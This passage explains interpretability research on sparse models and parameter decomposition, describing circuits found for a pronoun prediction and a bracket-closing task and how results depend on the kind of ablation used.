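Sparse training may encourage a separation between skills that doesn't exist in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and transferred the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. They regard this result as preliminary. Sparse models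 also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary model instead. Bushnaq and colleagues approximated each attention and MLP matrix in a model with 67 million parameters as a sum of simple pieces, each with one input direction and one output direction, like the components in the curvature edit. They trained the pieces so that the model needs as few as possible for each token and any combination of the others can be removed. The second condition prevents the common mistake of treating pieces as unused when they only cancel each other out. For example, if two pieces add 4 and −4 to the same logit, deleting both leaves the logit unchanged, but deleting only one changes it. The model used about 10,000 pieces overall and about 205 at each token. Pieces of attention matrices typically spanned several heads, so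 single heads may not be the natural units within attention either.

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6 per cent. With only six pieces active, four in MLPs and two in attention, the probability rises to 89.5 per cent. One path starts in the first block's MLP, which responds to "princess", and continues through the last block's attention, which moves the information to "lost". The other runs through the third block's MLP, which responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

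These six pieces can produce the right word when all the others are deleted, but they cannot suppress competing predictions when other pieces are active. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most harmful way to restore the deleted pieces, fully or partly, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05 per cent. A circuit chosen to withstand this kind of search had 150 pieces.

In the bracket task, removing the second block's attention output from the circuit left the probability of the right bracket at almost 100 per cent when all the pieces outside the circuit were off. When the researchers instead chose the most harmful settings for those pieces, the probability was 2.1 per cent. Whether the attention pieces look essential therefore depends on the kind of ablation used.

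In the full model, damaging either sublayer caused similar mistakes on this task. Deleting two pieces from MLP down matrices lowered the probability of ">" from 54.7 to 4.6 per cent, and deleting the third block's attention output pieces lowered it to 2 per cent. In both cases, the model shifted towards other closing marks, such as ")", so it still predicted that a bracket should close but no longer reliably predicted which one. This is a single prompt, but the result does not fit the idea that MLP damage removes knowledge while attention damage disrupts fluency.

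The decomposition is still imperfect. Random settings for the pieces that should not matter raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84 nats. The worst settings found in 20 steps of search changed its predictions by an average KL divergence of 0.83 nats, and the worst found in 160 steps changed them by 25.3 nats. Some pieces classed as unimportant must therefore affect the output, and the true circuits may be larger than the published ones.
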